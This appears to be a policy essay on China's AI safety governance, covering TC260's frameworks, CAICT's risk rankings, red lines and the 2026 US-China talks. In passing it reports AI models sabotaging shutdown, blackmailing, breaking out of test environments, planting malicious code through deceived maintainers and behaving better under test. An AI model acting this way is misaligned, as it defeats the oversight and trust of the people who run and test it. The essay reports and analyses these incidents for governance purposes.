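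Official media print probabilities but attribute them to foreigners. Zhong reported Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI gets completely out of control, along with the opposing view of Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, that such fears project human behaviour onto machines. (Hinton gave the BBC the same range for the chance of extinction.) Cao (2026), in *当AI开始“越界”，国际社会如何扎紧安全藩篱*, an article for the party newspaper *Guangming Daily*, quoted Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who sees a 60 per cent chance that by the end of 2028 AI systems will be able to create their own successors without human help. Neither writer offered their own figure, but the publication of Hinton's estimate in a party journal suggests that such numbers are not forbidden.

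### Li Qiang and Xi Jinping

Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative called for human control over AI in October 2023, and Premier Li Qiang described such control as a red line at Davos in January 2024. TC260 wrote the 2024 edition of its framework to carry out Xi's initiative, but the edition's four principles do not mention keeping AI under human control. TC260 added that wording in a fifth principle in 2025, so a leader's remark does not automatically appear in the technical documents.

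In July 2026 Xi told the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai that AI should "always remain under human control". According to The Straits Times, he also said the authorities should watch both the intrinsic and the derivative risks of AI. These categories appear to come from the technical committee TC260, which had added "derivative" risks to its framework ten months earlier.

Influence also ran the other way. Xi asked four "questions of the times" in Shanghai, including how people should live with machines that begin to think and how to guarantee safety when algorithms take part in decisions. He then made four proposals, including one to strengthen awareness of risk and ensure that AI is safe and controllable. Two months later, TC260 wrote in its preface that it was looking for the right answers to the four questions, and it adopted that proposal word for word as its guiding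 principle.

The fifth principle's sentence about building a firm bottom line also appears word for word in Zhong's July commentary. Zhong did not attribute it to Xi, but a commentator and a standards committee are unlikely to have written the same sentence independently, and Xi's speech is the most obvious common source.

Li and Xi said that AI must remain under human control, but neither gave a probability that this control would fail or said what would count as failure. A company whose engineers approve a thousand AI-written changes a day could therefore sincerely claim that its systems remain under human control.

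### What is binding and what is guidance

*China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, a 2025 article in the Chinese technology policy newsletter Geopolitechs, called the framework a governance "toolbox" rather than hard law. It noted that the internet regulator had not rushed to issue new binding rules after those on generative AI, and was keeping its influence through TC260's yearly updates.

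Guidance of this kind can quickly lead to formal standards. Sheehan and Singer compare the framework to the voluntary AI risk framework from NIST, the US standards agency, but expect China to turn its framework into binding standards much faster. Four months after the 2024 edition, TC260 released a draft plan of the technical standards needed to implement it. Some of those standards were in force by October 2025. Ten days after publishing the 2025 edition, TC260 invited organisations to help write a formal standard for grading risks.

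The standards that had taken effect by then were about labelling AI-generated content, which helps people spot fake videos but doesn't address the risk of a model copying itself. Sheehan and Singer also say that the main purpose of China's binding AI rules has been to control politically sensitive content. Catastrophic risks now appear in the guidance, but the binding rules mostly address other issues.

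The agent guidelines of May 2026 are more specific, listing "operational loss of control" as a security risk alongside data poisoning, manipulated algorithms and software vulnerabilities. The word "operational" suggests an agent that malfunctions during a task more than one that competes with humanity for power. The Straits Times describes what the guidelines require of developers but mentions no penalty for breaking them, so it is safer to treat them as official instructions that a regulator could later enforce than as a law with fines.

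Outside checks are optional in much of this system. Chinese standards let developers commission a third-party safety assessment, and they envisage outside researchers testing open models. But unlike Anthropic, China has not proposed independent monitors inside AI companies. Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry official responsible for AI, told a UN meeting in August 2026 that China was speeding up its research into broader AI legislation.

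Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) names the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the internet regulator's data and technology centre as two of the bodies that drafted the 2026 edition for TC260. State broadcaster CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) reports comments from two officials who worked on that edition. Wang Zhiwei of the data and technology centre said that China urgently needs routine professional testing for contaminated training data, hidden backdoors in open-source components and weak safety guardrails. Li Yangchun of the academy described a system in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results and regulators carry out spot checks.

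That would be a serious system if the spot checks were frequent and covered the right abilities. Neither official said that inspectors would test for self-replication or deception. Six weeks later, Hu was still recommending independent tests before the release of highly autonomous models, new tests after major updates, and human confirmation before an agent can touch money, important data or production equipment.

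### Did scientists or incidents change the wording?

The timing of the 2024 edition suggests that the scientists had some influence. They agreed on their list in Beijing in March 2024, and six months later the framework included four of the dangers on it: replication, power-seeking, weapons and cyberattacks. The scientists had also asked governments to register models above a set threshold of computing power or capability. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) recommends registering systems whose "computing and reasoning capacities" reach a certain threshold.

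TC260 probably did not copy the scientists' list. That list also included deception and self-improvement, neither of which was among the risks in the 2024 edition. Drafters working from the scientists' text are unlikely to have left out the rule against deception, since it makes the others enforceable. The 2024 edition also included self-awareness, which the scientists had not mentioned. TC260 could have found the idea of a reporting threshold based on computing power in an American executive order of October 2023. More likely, TC260 and the scientists drew on the same ideas about how advanced AI could go wrong.

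Experts had access to the drafting. According to Sheehan and Singer, the acknowledgements in the 2025 edition include leading research laboratories and universities, as well as Alibaba and Huawei. They also quote Hong Yanqing, a professor at Beijing Institute of Technology, who wrote in an explainer that the edition had brought AI's "existential risks" into policy considerations. An expert commentary on the regulator's own website went further and referred to a possible scenario of "AI breaking loose", The Straits Times reported. Neither commentary identifies who proposed the wording. Geopolitechs thought many academic debates about AI governance had limited influence on policy.

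The best textual evidence for expert influence predates the red lines. Xue Lan's committee called for permanent human control of AI in 2021, and Xi's initiative made a similar call in 2023. The same idea then appeared in TC260's framework in 2025 and Xi's speech in 2026. But Xue's committee was itself an official body, so this partly shows one part of the state borrowing from another.

The incidents of summer 2026 came too late to explain anything in the first two editions. Jiang (2025), in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, reports that TC260 attributed the 2025 edition, in its preface, to AI breakthroughs that were "beyond expectation", such as powerful reasoning models.

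The incidents explain much more of the 2026 edition. The case in TC260's box about models entering real systems to improve their test scores closely matches what OpenAI's models did to Hugging Face. Anthropic and Meta then disclosed incidents of their own. Cao writes that on 4 August the British AI Security Institute reported on 122 test runs with Anthropic and OpenAI models. In ten runs a model exceeded its authority, and the institute counted 19 violations in all. In the worst, a model tried to trick a software project's maintainers into accepting an update that would let it plant malicious code.

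Cao cited a commentator who said that AI intrusions were no longer improbable "black swans". Shao Pengming, a security scholar at Shenzhen Technology University, told him that AI's ability to act alone had crossed a new technical threshold while safety governance had fallen behind, and that this mattered more than whether AI had suddenly gone out of control.

These cases were also politically convenient. Cao and Zhong named only American companies as makers of misbehaving models. Zhong presented the OpenAI incident as an example of what Washington's market-led approach leads to, and Cao pointed out that Hugging Face had used a Chinese model to help stop the attack. An official body can more easily write that models deceive their testers when foreign companies have just admitted it. But TC260 named no company in its box, and a Chinese model, Kimi K3, had got around a British test environment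 in August.

The incidents probably changed an edition that was already under way. TC260 publishes a new edition every September, during the national cybersecurity week, and this one, whose Chinese text alone runs to 48 pages, came out less than two months after OpenAI's disclosure. The drafters are unlikely to have written the whole new appendix on managing AI agents in that time, but they could much more easily have added a box and sharpened a few sentences.

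The influence of scientists also overlaps with that of incidents. The models misbehaved during tests, and outsiders know about many of the violations because the British institute was looking for them. But a laboratory result alone did not change TC260's position much. Nine months after the first Fudan announcement, the 2025 edition still described self-replication as a future risk. TC260 may have had good reason for caution, since Shanghai AI Lab had by then placed both of the models behind that announcement in the green zone.

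## Does the framing change which risks are put first?

There is little sign that red lines or bottom-line thinking decide which risks Chinese institutions put first. A government can name a danger in its guidance without giving it much money or attention, and the rules that China enforces most firmly are mainly about content. When Chinese institutions rank AI risks, they give a lot of weight to how likely each harm is, and Western companies do something similar.

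### CAICT's ranking

CAICT, a state think tank, gave loss of control a medium-to-low priority in a 58-page report on AI safety published on 24 November 2025. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, CAICT accepted that AGI might become self-aware and escape human control, but ranked this risk lower because it was unlikely to happen soon. This is some evidence that bottom-line thinking does not set priorities, since a state think tank is where its influence would be likely to appear.

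CAICT considered the severity of the harm, its likelihood and the maturity of the technology involved.

| Priority | Risk | CAICT's reasons |
|---|---|---|
| High | Harms already appearing in current systems (no examples given) | Serious and likely |
| Medium | Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries | Less severe, but likely and based on mature technology |
| Medium to low | AGI becoming self-aware or escaping control | Extremely severe, but unlikely soon and based on immature technology |
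| Low | Uses still at the proof-of-concept stage; threats of limited scope | Little harm so far |

A chatbot that leaks information therefore ranks above a machine that nobody can switch off. A planner who started from the worst case would reverse that order, and so might one who minimised expected loss. Suppose a leak is certain to happen this year and loss of control would be a million times as harmful. By expected loss, the leak comes first only if the chance of losing control this year is below one in a million. CAICT gave no such figure. It seems to have combined verbal grades, which can't show that one harm is a million times worse than another.

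Counting technological maturity as a separate factor pushes AGI further down the ranking. Loss of control is unlikely soon mainly because the technology is immature, so the ranking partly counts the same fact twice.

CAICT was deciding what to work on now, but it also called for long-term monitoring and technical preparation for loss of control. A ministry can reasonably fix leaks this year while it prepares more slowly for AGI. The ranking would conflict with bottom-line thinking only if the preparation never came or came too late.

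CAICT had already recommended this method in *人工智能风险治理报告* (2024), a guide for industry on managing AI risk. It told organisations to estimate the potential loss from each risk, using tools such as probabilistic risk assessment, and then compare the risk's severity with what they are willing to accept. If the severity is far above that level, the risk is a high priority, and a company that can't reduce it soon should consider delaying or cancelling the system. Low-priority risks can be accepted and monitored. CAICT added that removing all risk is neither worth pursuing nor technically possible.

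Ranking risks partly by likelihood is ordinary corporate risk management, and it depends on knowing roughly how likely they are. The think tank CAICT ranked risks this way two months before it published *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (January 2026). In that report, it conceded that the probability of some harms, such as job losses and the use of AI for biological and chemical weapons, is hard to calculate.

Judgements of likelihood also go out of date quickly. The same issue of Concordia AI's newsletter describes PACEbench, a hacking test from Shanghai AI Lab and two partners, in which none of the seven frontier models tested could get past real defences such as a web application firewall. The researchers concluded that current models were not yet a significant threat. Five months later, the scientists meeting in London wrote that frontier models could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system.

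CAICT warned in 2024 that a low-priority risk can become a high one, and told organisations to review their rankings regularly. It seems to have partly followed its own advice by adding deception and loss of control to its safety benchmark in February 2026.

Two CAICT staff, Guo Sumin and Hu Naying, are also among the contributors to a much more alarming document, the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, which came out in the same month as the ranking. Zeng Yi co-led that report with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University. It warned of risks to human survival and proposed international emergency procedures for halting dangerous experiments and deployments. Guo and Hu may only have commented on a draft. Still, people at CAICT could acknowledge a threat to human survival and also rank it below data leaks.

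CAICT's November report did not discuss chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, although its president, Yu Xiaohui, had publicly stressed their importance. The ranking therefore does not fully reflect the organisation's concerns.

### A score with no room for catastrophe

A second Chinese ranking, in *Risk Analysis and Response Strategies of Large Language Models for Security Governance* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), leaves out catastrophe. The paper grades the risks of language models using 523 cases from January 2021 to December 2024, about 40 per cent of them American and 27 per cent Chinese. One of the co-authors is Fang Binxing, a computer scientist best known for helping to build China's internet censorship system.

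They adapted DREAD, a method that software engineers use to decide which security flaws to fix first. Its name comes from the five things it scores:

- damage, or how bad the harm is;
- reproducibility, or how reliably it happens again;
- exploitability, or how easy it is to trigger;
- affected users, or how many people it reaches;
- discoverability, or how easily someone can find the problem.

Each gets a score from 1 to 9. A panel of experts compared the factors in pairs to set their weights, which gave two formulas:

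Impact = 0.6 × damage + 0.4 × affected users

Likelihood = 0.4 × reproducibility + 0.4 × exploitability + 0.2 × discoverability

The two results are then looked up in a matrix that grades the risk high, medium or low.

Jia and colleagues work through the example of a search engine's chatbot that answered questions about the 50 most commonly prescribed drugs. Only 54 per cent of its 500 answers agreed with the scientific consensus, and 22 per cent could have led to serious harm or death. The researchers gave it 9 for damage, 7 for reproducibility, 8 for exploitability, 9 for affected users and 6 for discoverability. These scores give it an impact of 9 and a likelihood of 7.2, which makes it a high risk.

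The scale stops at 9, so an AI system that could kill everyone would get the same impact score as a chatbot that gives bad advice about medicines. Likelihood would then decide the order, and the chatbot would rank well above the system that could kill everyone.

Jia and colleagues avoid this result by keeping catastrophic risks out of the matrix. They describe these risks as extremely improbable, extremely harmful and deeply uncertain, with complicated causes, and say that specialists should assess them separately because they go beyond ordinary regulation. This resembles a red line in that nobody can trade a catastrophe against many smaller harms. But a red line specifies what a developer must not do, whereas Jia and colleagues don't say who the specialists would be, what would count as unacceptable or what should happen if they found it. A regulator who followed the paper would have detailed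 instructions for hallucinations, bias, privacy leaks and attacks on models, but almost none for loss of control.

The data would have made it hard to include anyway, because the ranking is built from past incidents, which provide little information about a disaster that has not yet happened. The discoverability score is another problem. A fault that is hard to notice gets a low score, which reduces its estimated likelihood. That makes sense for a software flaw that an attacker has to find first, but not for a model that hides its abilities from testers, because hiding them better would make the model look safer.

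Neither ranking is government policy, and two examples don't establish what every Chinese institution does. But they show that experts close to the Chinese state are willing to rank AI risks by likelihood, even though Chinese scientists who warn of extinction seldom say how likely it is.

### How different are the Western companies?

The safety policies of the leading AI companies are closer American and British equivalents of the Shanghai framework than p(doom) estimates, which are forecasts rather than rules. Like the framework, these policies set thresholds for dangerous abilities and set out what the company will do when a model reaches one. They don't depend on an estimate of the chance of extinction.

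OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework has two levels. A model with "High" capability in a dangerous area needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. These levels resemble Shanghai AI Lab's yellow and red zones, but the lab defines its red lines by outcomes, while OpenAI defines both levels by what a model can do.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in September 2025, sets "critical capability levels". Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gives most attention to chemical and biological weapons and to AI that speeds up AI research.

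| Danger | Beijing list | Shanghai tests, 2025 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Red line | Tested | Threshold | Threshold |
| Cyberattack | Red line | Tested | Threshold | Threshold |
| AI that improves AI | Red line | Tested narrowly | Threshold | Threshold |
| Self-replication | Red line | Tested | Under study | No separate threshold |
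| Deceiving testers or resisting control | Red line for deception | Tested | Under study | Provisional approach |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Not listed | Tested | Dropped | Threshold |

The lists overlap heavily, and the disagreements don't follow national lines. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025 and said it would deal with the problem in other ways. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework five months later, which puts it closer to Shanghai than to OpenAI on this point.

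OpenAI sorts risks in a similar way to CAICT. It sets thresholds only for risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to remedy. In April 2025, it decided that self-replication and deliberate underperformance in tests did not meet these criteria, and put them in a second group for further study. Seven months later, CAICT put loss of control in a lower tier for similar reasons, and called for monitoring and technical preparation.

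In the Beijing list, by contrast, self-replication and deception are full red lines, with the same status as weapons. This difference is more between scientists and institutions than between China and the West, since Bengio, Hinton and Russell also signed the list. Scientists writing a joint statement can give the risks equal status because they don't have to divide a budget between them.

Some differences remain. The Beijing list has no exception for competition, while OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Western companies also publish frameworks to state what they themselves will do, whereas the Shanghai framework is a template from a state-backed laboratory and Concordia AI that Chinese developers can decline to use.

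The company pledges differ in a similar way. Under the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies including China's Zhipu signed at the Seoul summit in May 2024, developers promised to set risk thresholds and to stop developing or deploying a model if the risk was too great. The domestic pledge that CAICT drafted for China's AI industry alliance that December covers risk management, the security of models, data and infrastructure, transparency, and research on frontier safety. A promise to research frontier safety is much weaker than a promise to stop development or deployment when the risk is too great.

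By January 2026, 22 companies had signed the domestic pledge, according to CAICT. Eighteen of them had published a total of 43 examples of their practices, including how they organised safety teams and ran adversarial tests. CAICT's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025) added the prevention of frontier risks and more international cooperation to the original pledge. Frontier risk therefore became a higher priority for the Chinese industry within eight months, though from a low starting point.

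### What gets tested and enforced

CAICT uses the phrase "red line" in its own testing, but mostly not for catastrophic risk. When it launched its AI Safety Benchmark in 2024, "bottom lines and red lines" (底线红线) was one type of content risk, alongside information leaks and social ethics. Its January 2026 advice to developers covered red lines and bottom lines first, using the example of Alibaba's compliance rules on personal information, content, model safety and intellectual property. It then covered frontier risks separately and told companies to decide how much risk they could accept there.

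CAICT's advice treats legal compliance as the fixed limit and frontier danger as a matter of degree. This is almost the reverse of what the scientists meant in Beijing, where they treated frontier dangers as absolute limits.

The tests required before release follow the same pattern. Chinese regulation relies on algorithm registration, safety assessments and enforcement campaigns. According to CAICT, the main rules target services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people. By November 2024, companies had registered nearly 2,500 algorithms for generating or altering media, and 252 generative AI products had completed the filing process. The rules don't require self-replication tests, so there is no comparable count for them.

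According to Concordia AI's summary, CAICT's November 2025 report noted that foreign safety tests tend to concentrate on frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese tests concentrate on whether models comply with domestic laws, policies and values. One Chinese example is M3-SafetyBench, which Yang and colleagues built from more than 170,000 test items and ran on 19 models. They introduce the problem as harmful output, such as ideological bias, hate speech and insults.

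ChinAI reports that CAICT and the financial technology company Ant Group tested DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, found sensitive material in 6 per cent of its reasoning, and called this a new type of content security risk. Safety researchers elsewhere value written reasoning because it may show that a model is planning to deceive someone.

Cyberattack has received the most practical attention of the red-line dangers, and it can be measured in existing products. In 2025, CAICT tested 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu, and rated two high risk, nine medium, three low and one controllable. When people without expertise asked for attack code, they got a working program in 32.7 per cent of attempts. About 9.5 per cent of the outputs could do real harm without any changes.

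Officials reacted quickly to OpenClaw, an AI agent that became popular in early 2026. In March, China's cybersecurity emergency team warned that hidden instructions on web pages could make the agent leak data. A week later the Ministry of State Security published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual" for OpenClaw users, warning that the agent could spread misinformation, according to Concordia AI. TC260 then produced a report on agents that proposed eight new standards, six of them for the next year or two. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes the report's main concerns as data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread between systems. TC260 also included limits on agents' autonomy and ways for people to intervene, which would also help against loss of control.

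The binding rule covered in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* is about AI companions for children. China has been slower to impose legal duties on frontier risk. According to the same issue, the AI clause added to the Cybersecurity Law creates no new requirements, and a standard on emergency response mentions frontier risks only briefly.

Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, has proposed giving the State Council explicit legal power to suspend the development or deployment of AI that threatens human survival, with strict conditions to prevent abuse. This is much closer to bottom-line thinking, but in the essay that Concordia AI summarises, he presented it as a step to take after China passes a comprehensive AI law. When he wrote the essay in 2025, legislators were not treating that law as urgent, and legal scholars disagreed about whether China needed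 one.

Research priorities are harder to measure. *The State of AI Safety in China* counted nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month on frontier AI safety in the six months before May 2024. The subjects included making models forget dangerous knowledge, misuse in biology and chemistry, and tests for power-seeking. The count is good evidence that such research was growing, but it doesn't show what share of Chinese safety research this work made up or how many of the papers were good.

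Some companies have since given up a little capability for safety. Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. The Next Web reported that this cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. The previous model had scored 33 per cent, so the new one was still far better at hacking. Under a strict reading of the Beijing list, the model would have been judged on whether it could carry out a serious attack alone, regardless of how much more dangerous it might have been without the cut.

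### What explains the order

The red-line framing doesn't determine which risks an institution puts first. CAICT uses the vocabulary but doesn't put catastrophic dangers first. The phrase is flexible enough that each institution can apply it to what it already cares about, which is self-replication for the scientists and often prohibited content for CAICT's testers.

Content control explains much of what China enforces. Regulators already had a system for supervising online speech, and they extended it to AI. China Media Project argues that the party's political goals remain central to its plans for AI and seriously constrain Chinese companies and scientists. But censorship can't explain the whole order of priorities. Chatbots leaking business data or giving patients the wrong dose also rank above loss of control, though neither is a political threat.

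Industrial policy explains those cases better. In August 2025 the State Council issued its "AI Plus" plan to spread AI through the economy. Five months later, CAICT wrote in a report that global attention was moving from broad risks to the safety problems that hold back industry. The report's chapters on practice cover banks, hospitals, transport, energy and telecoms. CAICT also reported that language models hallucinate in more than 10 per cent of outputs and multimodal models in more than 30 per cent, which is an obstacle to selling them to hospitals.

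CAICT knew about the more alarming evidence. The same report describes OpenAI's o3 sabotaging its own shutdown in 7 of 100 tests, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 resorting to blackmail in 84 per cent of runs of one test scenario, and models that behave better when they are being tested. It also notes that research on superintelligence is moving from theory into early practice, and that scientists have warned of its huge potential risks. Even so, its closing section places AI that surpasses human intelligence, and might become self-aware, in the distant future.

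Commercial priorities of this kind also exist outside China. CAICT pointed out that France had renamed the 2025 AI safety summit an "action" summit, and that Britain had changed its AI Safety Institute into an AI Security Institute. It took both changes as signs of a more practical approach. CAICT had an interest in presenting its own approach as part of a worldwide trend, but the examples are accurate.

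Chinese models being weaker may also have played a part. Most of the misbehaviour that CAICT described in January 2026 came from American systems, so an official responsible for Chinese products could reasonably conclude that loss of control was a more distant problem at home. If so, loss of control should move up the list as Chinese models improve, and there are some signs of that, such as CAICT's new tests and the staged release of Zhipu's GLM-5.3. But the causes are hard to separate, because American models were breaking out of their test environments during the same months, which would have alarmed Chinese officials whatever their own models could do.

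Industrial policy and content control therefore explain more of the order of risks than framing does, and weaker Chinese models are a plausible third cause. CAICT could help settle the question by repeating its 2025 ranking. A Chinese model got around a British test environment in August 2026, so if CAICT still gave loss of control a medium-to-low priority, the weakness of Chinese models would be a much less plausible explanation.

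## Do red lines make agreement between countries easier?

Countries can agree on a prohibition while disagreeing about the odds of disaster. The United States and China did so in 2024, when they agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, but that rule required very little of either country. They have announced no joint red line on how companies develop AI, and a proposal to slow development worldwide led to an angry exchange in September 2026.

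### Human control of nuclear weapons

Xi Jinping and President Joe Biden met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement was political, with no inspections or penalties, and covered only the decision itself. Either country may still use AI to watch for incoming missiles, judge whether an attack has begun and recommend a response. The two leaders did not specify how much time a person should have to consider that recommendation.

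Participants discussed this gap at the Athens Roundtable, a conference held in London in December 2025. According to The Future Society, which organised it, they warned that fast AI analysis could shorten the time for a nuclear decision so much that human oversight would mean almost nothing. They also said it would always be hard to verify whether a person in a military system was making the decision or only approving the machine's recommendation.

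Biden and Xi could agree that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons without estimating how often AI would make a mistake, because neither had much to gain from letting an AI system start a nuclear war. Even a leader who thought the chance of error was one in a million would want to make that decision himself. The main exception is a country that fears a surprise attack could kill its leaders, because it might want a machine to retaliate for them.

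### When the odds matter

Most proposed red lines would require governments to give up more than this. Suppose that a country gains 10 units if it alone breaks a rule, and its rival loses 10. If both break it, the gains and losses cancel out. Each country that breaks the rule also adds some chance of a disaster in which both would lose 1,000 units.

A relaxed government puts that added chance at 0.5 per cent. If it cheats, it expects to lose 5 units from the extra risk and gain 10, so it is tempted to cheat whatever its rival does. But if both cheat, neither gets an advantage and each expects to lose 10 units, so even the relaxed government would prefer a ban that both sides keep. A worried government that puts the chance at 5 per cent expects to lose 50 units by cheating, so it would hold back even without an agreement.

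The two governments can therefore sign the same ban even though their estimates differ by a factor of ten, but the less worried one will comply only if somebody checks. A government will comply without checks if q × D is greater than b, where q is the chance of disaster that its own breach adds, D is the damage it would suffer and b is the advantage it would gain. For nuclear launch decisions, b is close to zero, so almost any estimate of q meets this condition.

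Now suppose the forbidden activity would also make each country 20 units richer, even if both did it. The relaxed government would then expect to be 10 units better off without a ban, and would refuse to sign even if inspections were perfect. The worried government would still want the ban. So the two sides still have to discuss the odds when an activity is as profitable as building more capable AI.

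### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

The Future Society and CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines during the UN General Assembly in September 2025. It urges governments to reach an international political agreement on red lines by the end of 2026, with strong means of enforcing them. More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations have signed it.

The Chinese signatories include Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue Lan, Zeng Yi, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Zeng's Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and the company Z.ai. Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also signed.

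So many people could sign partly because the campaign endorses no particular red line and leaves the choice to later talks between scientists and diplomats. Its organisers offer only examples, such as bans on AI systems that copy themselves without authorisation, on undisclosed impersonation of humans, and on AI that people could not immediately shut down if they lost control of it. The signatories agreed that there should be limits without yet agreeing what they were, which is easier than agreeing on five specific ones, as scientists did in Beijing in 2024.

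CeSIA and The Future Society also overstate what governments have accepted. They say the United States and China agree on the principle that AI should not be given nuclear launch authority or "critical command-and-control decisions", but the Lima statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

The campaign still uses forecasts. Its organisers explain the 2026 deadline by citing experts whose median forecast was that AI systems could be copying themselves and spreading across the internet by 2027. People can support a prohibition without a forecast, but they need some idea of timing to decide how urgently to negotiate one.

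In its first six months the campaign held six workshops in five countries. The organisers say the same six subjects came up at every workshop: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety. They take this as a sign of possible convergence. But while they name Britain, Brazil, India, Japan and Singapore among the governments that took part, they do not name the United States or China.

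The Athens Roundtable gives a better idea of which specific rules people might accept. Its closed session on red lines brought together 76 experts from 16 countries, some of them from governments and leading AI companies. The Future Society lists proposals that drew notable support, including bans on:

- AI systems that can launch nuclear weapons on their own;
- AI help in developing chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
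- models that update their own weights while running;
- hidden communication between AI systems;
- direct access by advanced models to large financial or cloud computing services.

The last three are meant to prevent loss of control and are narrower than the corresponding Beijing lines. A ban on access to cloud services, for example, is easier to check than a ban on "unduly" seeking power. Participants thought any universal red line on loss of control would require cooperation between the United States and China, which they considered hard to secure. They broadly agreed that governments should proceed in small steps, through procurement rules, existing laws and model legislation, instead of waiting for a treaty.

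The campaign's organisers had hoped that by the end of 2026 either the UN General Assembly would pass a resolution welcoming red lines or a group of ministers would open treaty negotiations. In early December, there was no sign that governments would reach agreement in time. The last big meeting on The Future Society's calendar is the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Its host, President Donald Trump, told Asian and Pacific leaders in November that the United States opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, as EconoTimes reported in *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

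### The September 2026 dispute

In an essay of 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed a worldwide "pacing" of the most advanced AI. He predicted that unless researchers slowed down, a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months. He wrote that pacing would require cooperation with China, but also that China taking the lead would be a "grave danger" to America and everyone else, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

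Amodei combined the slowdown with measures against China. He asked Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from Chinese buyers, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote use of data centres abroad (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). These measures fit with a slowdown because a company with a large lead can slow down without losing first place. But a Chinese official would see that, under the plan, China was supposed to slow down while it was behind and remain behind.

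The *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI. *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), a *Global Times* report republished by People's Daily Online, mainly accused Anthropic of wanting to hold back its competitors. Xiao Qian, a researcher at Xue Lan's institute at Tsinghua, noted that Chinese open-source models compete with Anthropic's products. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance.

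Reports differ on what China's commerce ministry was criticizing. Stan presents its remarks about American "technological hegemony" as a response to Amodei. ABC News links the ministry's criticism to a separate dispute, in which American agencies accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from American models. The foreign ministry's reply is therefore clearer evidence of the government's view of the essay.

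Beijing did not reject the underlying risk. On the day Guo spoke, TC260 published the third edition of its safety framework, which includes warnings about self-improving AI and agents that attack on their own. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said there was "more common ground than people might assume" between Amodei and the Chinese government (The News International, *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?*, 2026). But Guo's word "fearmongering" suggests that officials rejected Amodei's account of how close the danger was, or at least the way he used it.

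It is harder to tell whether Chinese critics objected to the remedy or to the person proposing it. Amodei runs a competitor, and even the DeepSeek engineer Liu Shengyu, who feared the AI race as much as many Americans, did not want Anthropic to control the best models. *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported endorsements from Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, but they also run competitors, so their support can't have helped much. Chinese institutions had been willing to sign the Global Call a year earlier, when the request came from non-profit organisations and included no chip controls.

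Still, a neutral messenger would probably not have been enough. The Global Call asks for limits, not a general slowdown, and its signatories do not speak for the Chinese government. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia told reporters that China regards AI as a "core sovereignty capability" and is not receptive to a pause shaped by American companies. China's latest five-year plan also relies on AI for growth. In the earlier example, a slowdown means giving up the 20 units as well as the 10.

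Chip controls made an already difficult request much harder to accept. Lizzi Lee, of the Asia Society Policy Institute, asked what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States also restricted China's access to the computing power needed for the most advanced AI. Nobody had offered equal terms, so neither the foreign ministry nor the *Global Times* had to say whether Beijing would slow down under them.

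The US government was no keener on the idea. Trump played down calls for his government to slow AI development, saying that "whoever wins AI, wins". In the same month he called fears of extinction by AI a hoax, which put him further from Amodei's view of the danger than the Chinese government was.

### What the 2026 talks produced

American and Chinese officials nevertheless kept talking. Their teams discussed AI alongside trade in September, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Trump and Xi then met in Washington on 25 September and agreed to hold a regular dialogue about AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

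ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except for the name of the technology. The White House referred to a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, Trump's preferred term for all AI, while China's State Council referred to an AI dialogue. Neither announcement included a red line, a probability or a definition of an incident.

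The American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said there were "no specific new AI developments" from the meeting (Mills, 2026, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*). Beijing was more positive and called the dialogue an "important pathway" (The Express Tribune, 2026, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*). On 11 November, the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had announced the dialogue's launch (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026).

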